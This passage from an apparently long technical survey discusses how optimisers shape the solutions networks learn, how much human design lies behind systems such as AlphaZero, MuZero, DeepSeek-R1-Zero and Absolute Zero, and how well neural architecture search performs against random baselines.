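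The noise itself may not be essential either. Geiping and colleagues reported in 2021 that training on the whole of CIFAR-10 at every step could match stochastic training. To get there they trained for longer, limited the size of the gradients, and added a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The penalty has a theoretical basis. Barrett and Dherin had shown that gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ approximately follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on the loss

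$$\mathcal L+\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert^2$$

With small batches, the extra term averages the squared gradients of the separate batches, so it also penalises solutions on which the batches disagree. In this experiment, people could therefore replace one of the optimiser's biases with a term they wrote into the loss. However, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a penalty which ignores the gradient is not an easy substitute.

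### Designing optimisers for their solutions

Pascanu and colleagues think the field has judged optimisers too narrowly, by how quickly they reach a minimum, a standard borrowed from convex problems. In a neural network, different optimisers can reach different minima, so they want researchers to design optimisers for the properties of their solutions, such as sparsity or resistance to forgetting. They add that the architecture determines only which functions a network can represent, while the optimiser narrows these down to the functions that training can reach. For example, a recurrent network can in theory carry out any computation, but gradient descent may never find some solutions because the gradient vanishes.

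Their example of a designed bias starts from Powerpropagation, a method that raises each weight to a power inside the network so that training favours sparse solutions. They point out that an engineer can get the same effect by leaving the network alone and scaling each weight's step by the weight's own size:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\,\lvert w_i\rvert^{\beta}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_i}$$

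In the two-weight model, with $\beta=1$, both weights starting at 0.01 and very small steps, this rule reaches weights of 0.16 and 2.42. That is close to the sparse solution of 0 and 2.5, although the loss contains no penalty. As with small initial weights in the model of Woodworth and colleagues, the weight with the larger input grows faster and ends up producing most of the output. Pascanu and colleagues accept that the rule slows training and needs careful tuning.

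Pascanu and colleagues also ran two small experiments on forgetting. A network that learns one task after another usually gets worse at the earlier ones. Gradient descent computes each derivative as if the other weights were fixed, so when several weights could correct the same error, it changes all of them, overshoots, and then has to correct itself. They suspect that this spreads each task over more of the network than the task needs. Shampoo takes some account of how weights interact, so it should leave more of the network free for later tasks.

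In the first experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned three versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one after another. Each version rearranged the pixels differently. Pascanu and colleagues tuned Shampoo, AdamW and stochastic gradient descent separately and gave all three the same initial weights in each of ten runs. Shampoo had the best average accuracy on the three tasks after training on all of them. With 100 hidden units, the networks trained with Shampoo also had representations with the lowest effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the representations use.

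In the second experiment, a two-layer network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. When trained with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair. It also forgot when trained with Shampoo, but it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its representations of different digits were less similar than with Adam. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate the difference between the optimisers.

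These examples, which Pascanu and colleagues compare to thought experiments, used tiny networks on one of the easiest image datasets. The first also used test error to decide when to stop training on each task. The results make the thesis plausible but are weak evidence about large models.

Pascanu and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that engineers could build the same bias into the network instead, as Powerpropagation does. They agree, but note that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can change the optimiser but usually not the architecture. The second is that people should not write biases by hand when a system could learn from data. They reply that every current system already has biases from its designers' choices, whether or not the designers know about them, so it is better to choose them deliberately. The relocation argument also applies here, since an engineer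 who picks an optimiser for speed gets its bias too.

### What Adam, SGD and Muon learn

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare what networks learn when trained with different optimisers. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) tend to rely on the simplest features that fit the training data, while those trained with Adam learn a richer set. Adam also did better than SGD on six datasets with features that predict the category in training but not elsewhere.

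Muon learns all directions at once, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that this can also be a disadvantage. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, taking time proportional to $1/s$ for a component of strength $s$. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate and finishes each in time proportional to $\sqrt s$. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long. Gradient descent therefore passes through simpler solutions that Muon skips.

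To test how the optimisers handle a misleading feature, they lit one pixel in every MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit, and then tested the networks on images without the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, because it learned the shapes of the digits first, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. So the result for Adam is not a general rule, and which optimiser does better depends on whether the misleading feature is stronger or weaker than the useful one.

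Another of their experiments clearly shows how the optimiser can determine which perfect fit a network learns. A linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through one shared layer, and the same simple rule linked every input to every output. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD got the other 35 combinations right. Its shared layer had a rank of about 4, matching the four items in the task, while the rank with simplified Muon was much higher.

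A small transformer behaved similarly after learning to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it could not. Dragutinović and colleagues prefer SGD, but they did not test for this effect in large models, and nobody yet knows how to train large language models reliably with SGD.

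In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about Muon from larger networks. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and GPT-2-style language models on web text, then tested them on damaged inputs and new tasks.

| Model and measure | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on damaged images (%) | 28.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
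| Small Vision Transformer, accuracy on damaged images (%) | 54.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 |
| Small Vision Transformer, accuracy on car models (%) | 44.8 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Small Vision Transformer, effective rank | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-2, perplexity on text with typing errors | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2, effective rank | 11.1 | – | 16.0 |

For the car models, Ruan and colleagues retrained only the last layer. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Muon had the best score in every row that reports accuracy or perplexity, though its lead over SGD on the ResNet is about as large as the variation between runs. SGD beat Adam on the convolutional network but lost to it on the transformer, so the effect of an optimiser depends on the architecture.

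Ruan and colleagues attribute Muon's better transfer to its higher effective rank. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because the Vision Transformer trained with SGD had a higher rank than the one trained with Adam but lower accuracy on both tests. In a single run of a GPT-2 model with 354 million parameters, Muon's rank was only slightly higher than Adam's, at 29.7 against 28.3. The explanation is also in some tension with that of Pascanu and colleagues, who credited a *lower* rank for Shampoo's resistance to forgetting, even though Shampoo and Muon take nearly the same kind of step. The networks and tasks were very different, and rank may not be a good summary of what a network has learned.

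Muon's models may also have done better on damaged inputs because they were further along in training, rather than because they learned different features. Ruan and colleagues gave each optimiser the same amount of training, and Muon learns faster. They do prove that Muon has a larger margin than Adam at the same loss, but only for a one-layer classifier with idealised inputs.

### Delayed generalisation

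Training can also reach one solution that fits the data and later move to another. In grokking, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on test examples for a long time before it starts to generalise. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (February 2026), Singh, Misra and Orvieto studied how design choices change this delay. Their one-layer transformers, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, learned to add the two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113.

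Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay both shortened the delay before the network generalised. Layer normalisation also shortened it, depending on where it was applied. Normalising the input to the fully connected part worked best, apparently because the network had been using the size of that input as a shortcut for memorising. Normalising only the queries and keys lengthened the delay, and that network did not generalise within 10,000 epochs. In the main comparison of four layouts, every network eventually learned the same kind of solution, which represents numbers as periodic waves, so the design choices there affected how soon the networks generalised more than what they learned.

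An earlier theory held that grokking is a switch from lazy training to feature learning. Its supporters controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by $\alpha$ and dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, which keeps the steps comparable for plain gradient descent with squared error. Singh and colleagues used AdamW and a classification loss. With AdamW, the factor nearly cancels:

$$-\eta\,\frac{\alpha\,m}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 v}}=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v}$$

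Dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ then changes the real step size, and with it the strength of the weight decay. When Singh and colleagues did this, a larger $\alpha$ delayed generalisation, but it sped up generalisation when they kept the learning rate fixed. The network's features also changed throughout training, which doesn't fit a lazy phase followed by a sudden switch. The study used AdamW and the same addition task throughout, so it shows that training settings matter for grokking but does not compare optimisers.

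### Whether large models differ only in training speed

Developers of language models mostly choose an optimiser for its efficiency. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), for instance, compares 11 methods on efficiency, stability and final performance. If all of them lead to roughly the same model, this is the right way to choose, and the toy examples above have little practical importance.

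The best evidence for that view comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who tested whether a better optimiser helps more with some text than with other text in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained language models with 124 million, 0.7 billion and 4.5 billion parameters using six optimisers, including Adam, Muon and Lion, the last of which was discovered by a search program. Within each size, all models started with the same weights and saw the same text in the same order.

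The choice of optimiser hardly changed which text was harder to predict. After 10,000 steps, the smallest Muon model's loss was about 0.07 lower than the Adam model's on nearly all of 20,480 batches of held-out text, whether the batch was easy or hard. For all five alternatives to Adam, a measure of agreement on the relative difficulty of different text rose above 0.95 out of 1 after about 2,000 steps. However, the models' weights and hidden states grew less alike as training went on.

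Moderate changes to the architecture, such as a different activation function or position encoding, also left the pattern intact, but changing the training data disrupted it. A model trained on academic papers or computer code never reached the same agreement with one trained on web text, even when both used Adam. For ordinary text, then, what a language model predicts well or poorly depends much more on its training data than on its optimiser.

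This result also casts doubt on part of the case for Muon's features. The perplexities that Ruan and colleagues report for GPT-2 on text with typing errors imply that Muon lowers the loss by about 0.05, which is no more than the 0.07 that Zhang and colleagues found on clean text with a model of the same size. The training runs were not identical, but Muon's apparent robustness to typing errors may only reflect its generally lower loss.

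Zhang and colleagues measured agreement mainly on averages over groups of tokens, which could hide differences on individual tokens. Agreement was weaker on academic papers and code when the models had trained only on web text, though it generally grew with training. Dragutinović and colleagues found their largest differences on cases missing from the training data, and an average over familiar text would not reveal those differences.

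*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, warns that two of them may reach similar loss and still produce models that behave differently on later tasks. The worry is reasonable, because Han and colleagues observed this in models that differed only in weight decay.

In October 2026, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* tested whether the optimiser used in pretraining has a lasting effect on a model. The researchers varied the share of Muon and AdamW updates separately in pretraining and fine-tuning, and measured average performance on six benchmarks with three random seeds. Using the same optimiser in both stages brought little benefit on the benchmarks. Models pretrained partly with Muon did better on average, but they had already reached a lower loss before fine-tuning. Matching the optimisers did reduce how much the models forgot of their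 pretraining text, which benchmark scores after fine-tuning would not have shown.

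## Claims of learning without human knowledge

People chose the architecture, regularisers and optimiser of nearly every system described so far. Some developers nevertheless say that a system learned without human knowledge or human intervention. Such a claim can mean at least four things:

- No designed features: nobody wrote rules for computing useful quantities from the raw input.
- No human examples: the system did not train on anything that people did, wrote or labelled.
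- No task knowledge: nobody gave the system facts about the particular problem.
- No human design: nobody chose the learning system itself.

A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest learned its own features, but people had labelled every training photograph. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the chess program Meep, which started from random weights and learned by playing against itself, but evaluated positions with features that people had written.

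Developers often conflate these meanings. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project at Google DeepMind, said in WGBH's *Computer Learns To Play Go At Superhuman Levels Without Human Knowledge* (2017) that the program learned "without any human examples or features or intervention from humans". Its training lasted about three days and 4.9 million games, according to Wollowski's lecture summary, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2024). The phrase "intervention from humans" may refer only to someone stepping in during training, which would not happen in most ordinary training runs either.

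### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The original AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games and also received some hand-designed features of the position. AlphaGo Zero used neither. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program began with random play and after three days won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. They describe their long-term aim as superhuman performance "with no human input", and the program as a step towards it.

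AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the result, $v$. Before each move in training, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores 800 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. The proportion of simulations that begin with each move, $\boldsymbol\pi$, is usually a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$ because the search has looked ahead. Once the game ends with result $z$, training reduces

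$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^\top\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term improves the prediction of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third is weight decay. If the network gave a move 10% and the search then used 480 of its 800 simulations on it, the new target is 60%. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets.

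AlphaZero learned its chess strategy from self-play, without training on human games. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. During training it also came to play all 12 of the most common human openings.

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero had no domain knowledge except the rules, and they listed what they had supplied. The search used the rules to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. The inputs and outputs had the shape of the board. For chess, the input was a stack of 119 grids recording the pieces in the last eight positions and facts such as whether castling was still legal. The designers also set a maximum game length and scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

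When AlphaZero's team replaced the grid of possible chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical. AlphaZero also dropped AlphaGo Zero's assumption that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters, which is true of Go but not of chess. It used the same search settings for all three games, although an automatic procedure had originally tuned them for AlphaGo Zero.

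The list leaves out the tree search, the convolutional network with residual connections, and the training method because none of these is specific to a game, but they contributed a great deal to the program's strength. On the Elo scale of playing strength, DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and its network without search at 3,055. If the scale holds over a gap this wide, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Adding residual connections had raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 points, enough to win about 97% of games against the version without them. In *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter* (2017), AFP quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, as saying that the insights that improved the program were "due to humans, not any piece of software".

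AlphaGo Zero's 100 to 0 win over the version that beat Lee Sedol is weak evidence about the effect of human examples, because the two programs also had different networks. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used much the same network design and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. Its rating was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. More than three-quarters of the improvement from that version to AlphaGo Zero came before DeepMind stopped using human games. AlphaGo Zero still beat Master by 89 games to 11, so human examples were at least unnecessary and may have limited the program.

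### Marcus's criticism and the reply

The psychologist Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected to DeepMind's description of these programs as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. He treats cognition as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition}=f(a,r,k,e)$$

Here $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in representations, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. In a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be very small, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. In DeepMind's programs none of the three was zero, because programmers supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the layout of the board and the rules. Someone also had to know enough about the games to use board symmetries for Go but not for chess.

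Marcus compares these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, without rules or tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go without success and never reported the failure. He has no direct evidence for this, but the Elo ratings support his more important inference that AlphaGo's strength came partly from structure people had built in.

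Marcus also points out that the programs were in one respect more specialised than people. A human player can move to a board of a different size, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game. Marcus thought a trained AlphaZero network could do neither. The same method worked for three games, but each trained network played only one, and *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

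The best defense of these claims is that the built-in parts are general and contain no strategy. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but a beginner can know them perfectly and still play badly. Buckner (2023) argues in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that tree search is compatible with empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience, as long as the same search works in many other domains. He is more suspicious of fitting the convolutional layers to Go. The success of these layers at chess helps to answer that worry. Chess suits convolution less well because a pawn has extra options on some ranks and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

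The reply refutes any suggestion that DeepMind had hidden expert Go knowledge in the program. The phrase *tabula rasa* is still inaccurate, because the program did not learn to search. Marcus expected the same machinery to work for two-player games in which nothing is hidden or left to chance, but doubted that it would work much beyond them. The poker program DeepStack, for example, needed different built-in structures.

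### What MuZero removed

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the rules out of the search. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions:

$$s^0=h(\text{observations}),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (\mathbf{p}^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, $s^0$. For each move $a^k$ that the search considers, $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next list. The function $f$ then gives move probabilities and a predicted outcome, as AlphaZero's network did. The list $s^k$ need not resemble a board. Training adjusts all three functions together so that the predictions for five steps ahead match the rewards, results and search outcomes that followed.

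MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It outscored the best previous program in 42 of 57 Atari games. Its learned model of Go still worked in searches of up to ten seconds a move, although searches in training took about a tenth of a second.

| Supplied by people | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No | No |
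| Hand-designed features of the position | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rules for simulating moves in the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the same sequence and adds that MuZero uses the real game only when it makes a move. The game program still enforces the rules then and returns the result, so MuZero learns the rules from an environment that people programmed with them.

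MuZero is a fair test of two predictions Marcus had made a year earlier. He thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of the built-in knowledge, and that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than the separate systems for each had. He was wrong about removing the rules of the games, and largely wrong about the machinery, since one algorithm handled both kinds of game with less task knowledge than AlphaZero had. He was right that tree search would stay. The designers also chose some settings separately for each kind of game, including 800 simulations per move for board games and 50 for Atari.

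MuZero has almost no built-in knowledge of its tasks, but it still contains a lot of human design. In one experiment, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept its network but replaced its training objective with an older one that uses no search. On Ms. Pac-Man, the altered program learned much more slowly and ended with a far lower score.

### Sutton's argument about computation

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), saw this history as part of a longer pattern. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation can make progress only by adding what they know about the problem. This helps in the short run, but the gains level off, and the additions make the system less able to use the extra computation that later becomes available. Methods that keep improving with more computation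 then overtake that system. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving in this way without limit.

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives four cases in which general methods that relied on computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced edge detectors and SIFT features.

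The chess case is weaker than Sutton makes it sound. Silver and colleagues say that Deep Blue was built much like later chess programs, which evaluated positions with features that grandmasters had helped to design. So Deep Blue won with both massive search and a good deal of human knowledge. AlphaZero did without that knowledge and searched far less, examining about 80,000 chess positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. This supports Sutton's claim about learning more than his claim about search. He also picked his cases after the outcome was known, and did not look for built-in knowledge that had lasted.

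The essay leaves more room for human input than people often suppose. Sutton agrees that human knowledge helps at first, and says that using it and relying on computation "need not run counter to each other". He wants designers to build in "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world on their own. He also acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution and some kinds of invariance.

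People designed search and learning too, and Brooks and Merity both made arguments like this against Sutton, as the opening section described. The objection refutes anyone who claims there was no human design, but Sutton never claimed that. He can accept the point because he objects to building in what people have discovered, not to building in methods of discovery. A programmer can write a tree search without knowing a single good chess move.

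Distinguishing a method from a discovery is harder. Sutton lists symmetries among what designers should leave out, yet convolution builds in a symmetry. Buckner suggests a practical reading, in which a structural change is worthwhile if the system then turns more computation into better performance. By that standard, the results for images and molecules in earlier sections are mixed. Engineers can apply the test only after running the experiment, so they cannot use it to predict which assumptions will last.

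### Sutton on language models

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify ever larger language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel asked whether these models confirm the lesson. Sutton thought the question was open because language models use enormous amounts of computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to run out of human text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would make them another example of the lesson.

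Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, and mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is always possible in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people become attached to that knowledge. AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent for his view, but a Go program can easily play millions of games, and the result of each is exactly determined by the rules. Few tasks outside games and mathematics offer these conditions, so the precedent may not carry over.

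Sutton has also argued, as Brooks might have, that when a network generalises well, "The researchers did it", because they kept trying representations until one worked. He added that gradient descent will solve the training problems but won't help with new ones. His first remark fits much of the history of architectures and activation functions. The second is too strong, because gradient descent's bias towards certain solutions can help a model generalise, as it did in the matrix experiments described earlier.

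He also called the lesson an observation about 70 years of research, not a law, and said it might not apply to the next 70.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, mainly for a correct final result and partly for following the required format. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

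$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. It also began to write longer solutions and to go back and check its own steps, although nobody had demonstrated either behavior in this stage of training.

"Zero" has a narrower meaning here than in AlphaGo Zero, whose network started from random weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it written by people. Under the formula, if every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore needed some early successes, and human text provided them. A model that solves a problem 16% of the time has a 94% chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. The answers in this competition are whole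 numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would succeed at least once in only 1.6% of groups, and a network with random weights would hardly ever write a number in the required place.

Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the underlying model sometimes stopped to correct itself before any reinforcement learning, so it may have acquired this behavior from its earlier training. Training with rewards then made the model do this regularly.

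DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without human examples only in the sense that its final stage of training included no worked solutions. People still supplied questions with known answers, a program to check the model's answers, and an instruction to reason before answering. Because nothing rewarded readability, the model mixed languages in its reasoning. For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language, even though that reward slightly lowered accuracy.

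*Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), also removed the questions. One language model both invents short programming tasks and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate, inventing the task earns

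$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and zero for a task that it always or never solves. This keeps the tasks hard but possible. The seven-billion-parameter model did better on average in mathematics and coding than similar models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people.

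This is much closer to self-play in Go, with the interpreter in place of the rules. But the model had again been pretrained on human text and code, and people chose the three types of task and the reward formula. Larger starting models also gained more: 5.7 points for three billion parameters, 10.2 for seven billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. So self-play seems to have built on pretraining rather than replaced it.

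### What people still supply to a language model

A present-day language model depends on people in many ways, even though other models now do part of the work:

- People wrote most of the original text. Engineers decide which sources to include, which documents to filter out and how often to repeat the rest.
- Engineers choose the tokeniser, architecture, optimiser and training settings, or the procedure that searches for them.
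- People write example answers, compare the model's answers with each other, and write descriptions of how it should behave.
- For reinforcement learning, engineers pick the tasks, build the environments and checking programs, and decide what earns a reward.
- Developers choose the tests by which they judge the model, and which version to release.

Only the choices in the second group are clearly inductive biases in the strict sense, since most of the others reach the model as training data or as a goal. These others may matter more, as the training text did in the previous section's comparison of optimisers. Text or judgements from another model still include a human contribution, because that model also learned from people.

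### Whether a general bias is innate knowledge

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about people. Nativists hold that the mind starts with a good deal of specialised knowledge or machinery, and empiricists that it learns most things using a few general abilities. Robert Long's *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (2024) applies the distinction to machines. A nativist system starts with some domain-specific features, while an empiricist system starts with only general ones.

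By this definition, a general-purpose bias is not the kind of innate knowledge that nativists defend. Buckner reaches the same conclusion through history. When John Locke compared the mind to blank paper, he meant that it starts without ideas, and he assumed that people are born with abilities such as memory. Buckner also repeats W. V. Quine's remark that even the behaviourists "knowingly and cheerfully" relied heavily on innate mechanisms. By contrast, Descartes and Leibniz thought that practically all of Euclid's geometry was innate. Convolution assumes far less about space than they did, and it also works on non-spatial data with the right kind of pattern.

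Marcus gives the opposite answer. He calls anything a system has without learning it "innate", however general it is. He quotes LeCun's own 1989 paper on convolutional networks, which justified the design by the need to build in "some a priori knowledge about the task". Another argument for this view is that convolution makes an assumption that can be false for a dataset, as it was for some of the tables of measurements described earlier, so the assumption has some content. The people who introduced it had reasons from biology and from images to think it true.

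Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "innate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, philosophers still disagree about whether any general account of innateness is satisfactory. Long's definition is more useful for engineering because engineers can ask how many domains an assumption suits. AlphaZero's inputs for castling rights suit only chess, tree search suits many games and planning problems, and weight decay suits almost any domain. On this scale, AlphaZero is partly nativist and MuZero is less so.

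Evidence about human minds does not settle whether machines need built-in knowledge. Margolis and Laurence argue in *In Defense of Nativism* that neither nativism nor empiricism should be the default, and that the evidence on human minds favours nativism. A common argument for nativism is that children learn too much from too little experience for experience alone to explain it. Long replies that machines often have far more data than a child, so the argument does not show that they need specialised starting knowledge. He accepts that building in such knowledge can save time, but thinks the record Sutton describes makes the empiricist approach more practical.

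Long also considers evolution a compelling argument against the claim that human-level AI has to be nativist. Marcus anticipated a version of this argument, writing that evolution produces creatures with prior knowledge and that calling the process "learning" only changes the label. On his view, a bias found by an automatic search would be just as innate to the resulting system as one programmed by an engineer.

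## Automated design of architectures and training methods

Programs can now make many of the choices described in earlier sections. In architecture search, a person defines a set of possible networks (the search space), a way to pick candidates from it (the search method), and a way to score them, usually by their accuracy on held-out examples. The program then looks for a candidate with a high score.

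### Searching for a convolutional network

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) wrote each architecture as a string of settings and trained a second network, the controller, to produce such strings. For every layer, the controller chose a filter height and a filter width, each from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 options per layer and about $10^{27}$ possible 15-layer networks, before counting optional connections between layers.

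The program trained each proposed network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward $R$ was the cube of that accuracy, which makes an improvement from 90% to 92% worth about five points instead of two. In its simplest form, the controller's update is

$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c + \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\log P(a;\theta_c)$$

where $P(a;\theta_c)$ is the probability the controller gave to the choices $a$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. Choices that led to an above-average network become more likely.

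The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on separate graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, says the search took two weeks, which comes to 11,200 processor-days, and credits the result with reviving interest in the field.

| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller chooses filters and connections | 15 | 5.50 |
| Controller also chooses how far filters move at each step | 20 | 6.01 |
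| People add two pooling layers and group the layers in threes | 39 | 4.47 |
| People also add 40 filters to every layer | 39 | 3.65 |
| DenseNet, a similar human design | 100 | 3.74 |

Giving the controller more freedom made the result worse, and the lowest error came after Zoph and Le had edited the design themselves. They also fixed the activation function, batch normalisation, optimiser and data augmentation in advance, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay afterwards. The controller still made useful choices, since the 15-layer network's error rose to 7.97% when Zoph and Le removed all its skip connections.

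### Random search as a baseline

DARTS, a leading search method, blends all the options in a search space, learns their proportions by gradient descent and keeps the strongest. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much this procedure contributes by replacing it with random choice in the same search spaces.

The random search had two versions. The first trains many random architectures briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. The second trains one set of weights shared by all the architectures. Each training step picks a random architecture and updates only the weights it uses. After this training, the program can rank thousands of architectures without training each one separately. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a collection of text for language modelling.

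| Method | CIFAR-10 error (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Best of a few random candidates (24 and 8) | 3.29 | 59.4 |
| Random, weak candidates dropped early | 3.03 | 56.4 |
| Random, common weights | 2.85 | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 | 55.9 |
| Human designs | 2.56 | 54.4 |

The human-designed network for images had about six times as many parameters as the one found by random search with shared weights, but the human-designed network for text was no larger than the networks it was compared with. When the random search with shared weights was repeated, it gave an average error of 2.92% over six runs on images and a perplexity of 56.5 in a second run on text. The gap between DARTS and random search is therefore about as large as the variation between runs. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 search papers from major conferences and found that none supplied everything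 needed to reproduce its results exactly.

The size of the search space helps to explain why random choice does so well. For text, a candidate has eight steps, each applying one of four functions to one earlier result. There are $8!\times4^8$, or about 2.6 billion, such designs, so specifying one takes about 31 bits. Picking the best of 300 random designs determines only about 8 of those bits, and the rest are left to chance. Even the best of eight random designs had a perplexity of 59.4, compared with 64.0 for a network of similar size from Zoph and Le's search, which used much more computation. Training methods had improved between the two results, but if almost any candidate works fairly well, the people who defined the space have already done much of the design.

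They had also settled the most important question about images, whether to build in locality, by limiting the search to convolutions, pooling and no connection. The search therefore could not have found a network that works without locality.

### Searches with fewer built-in parts

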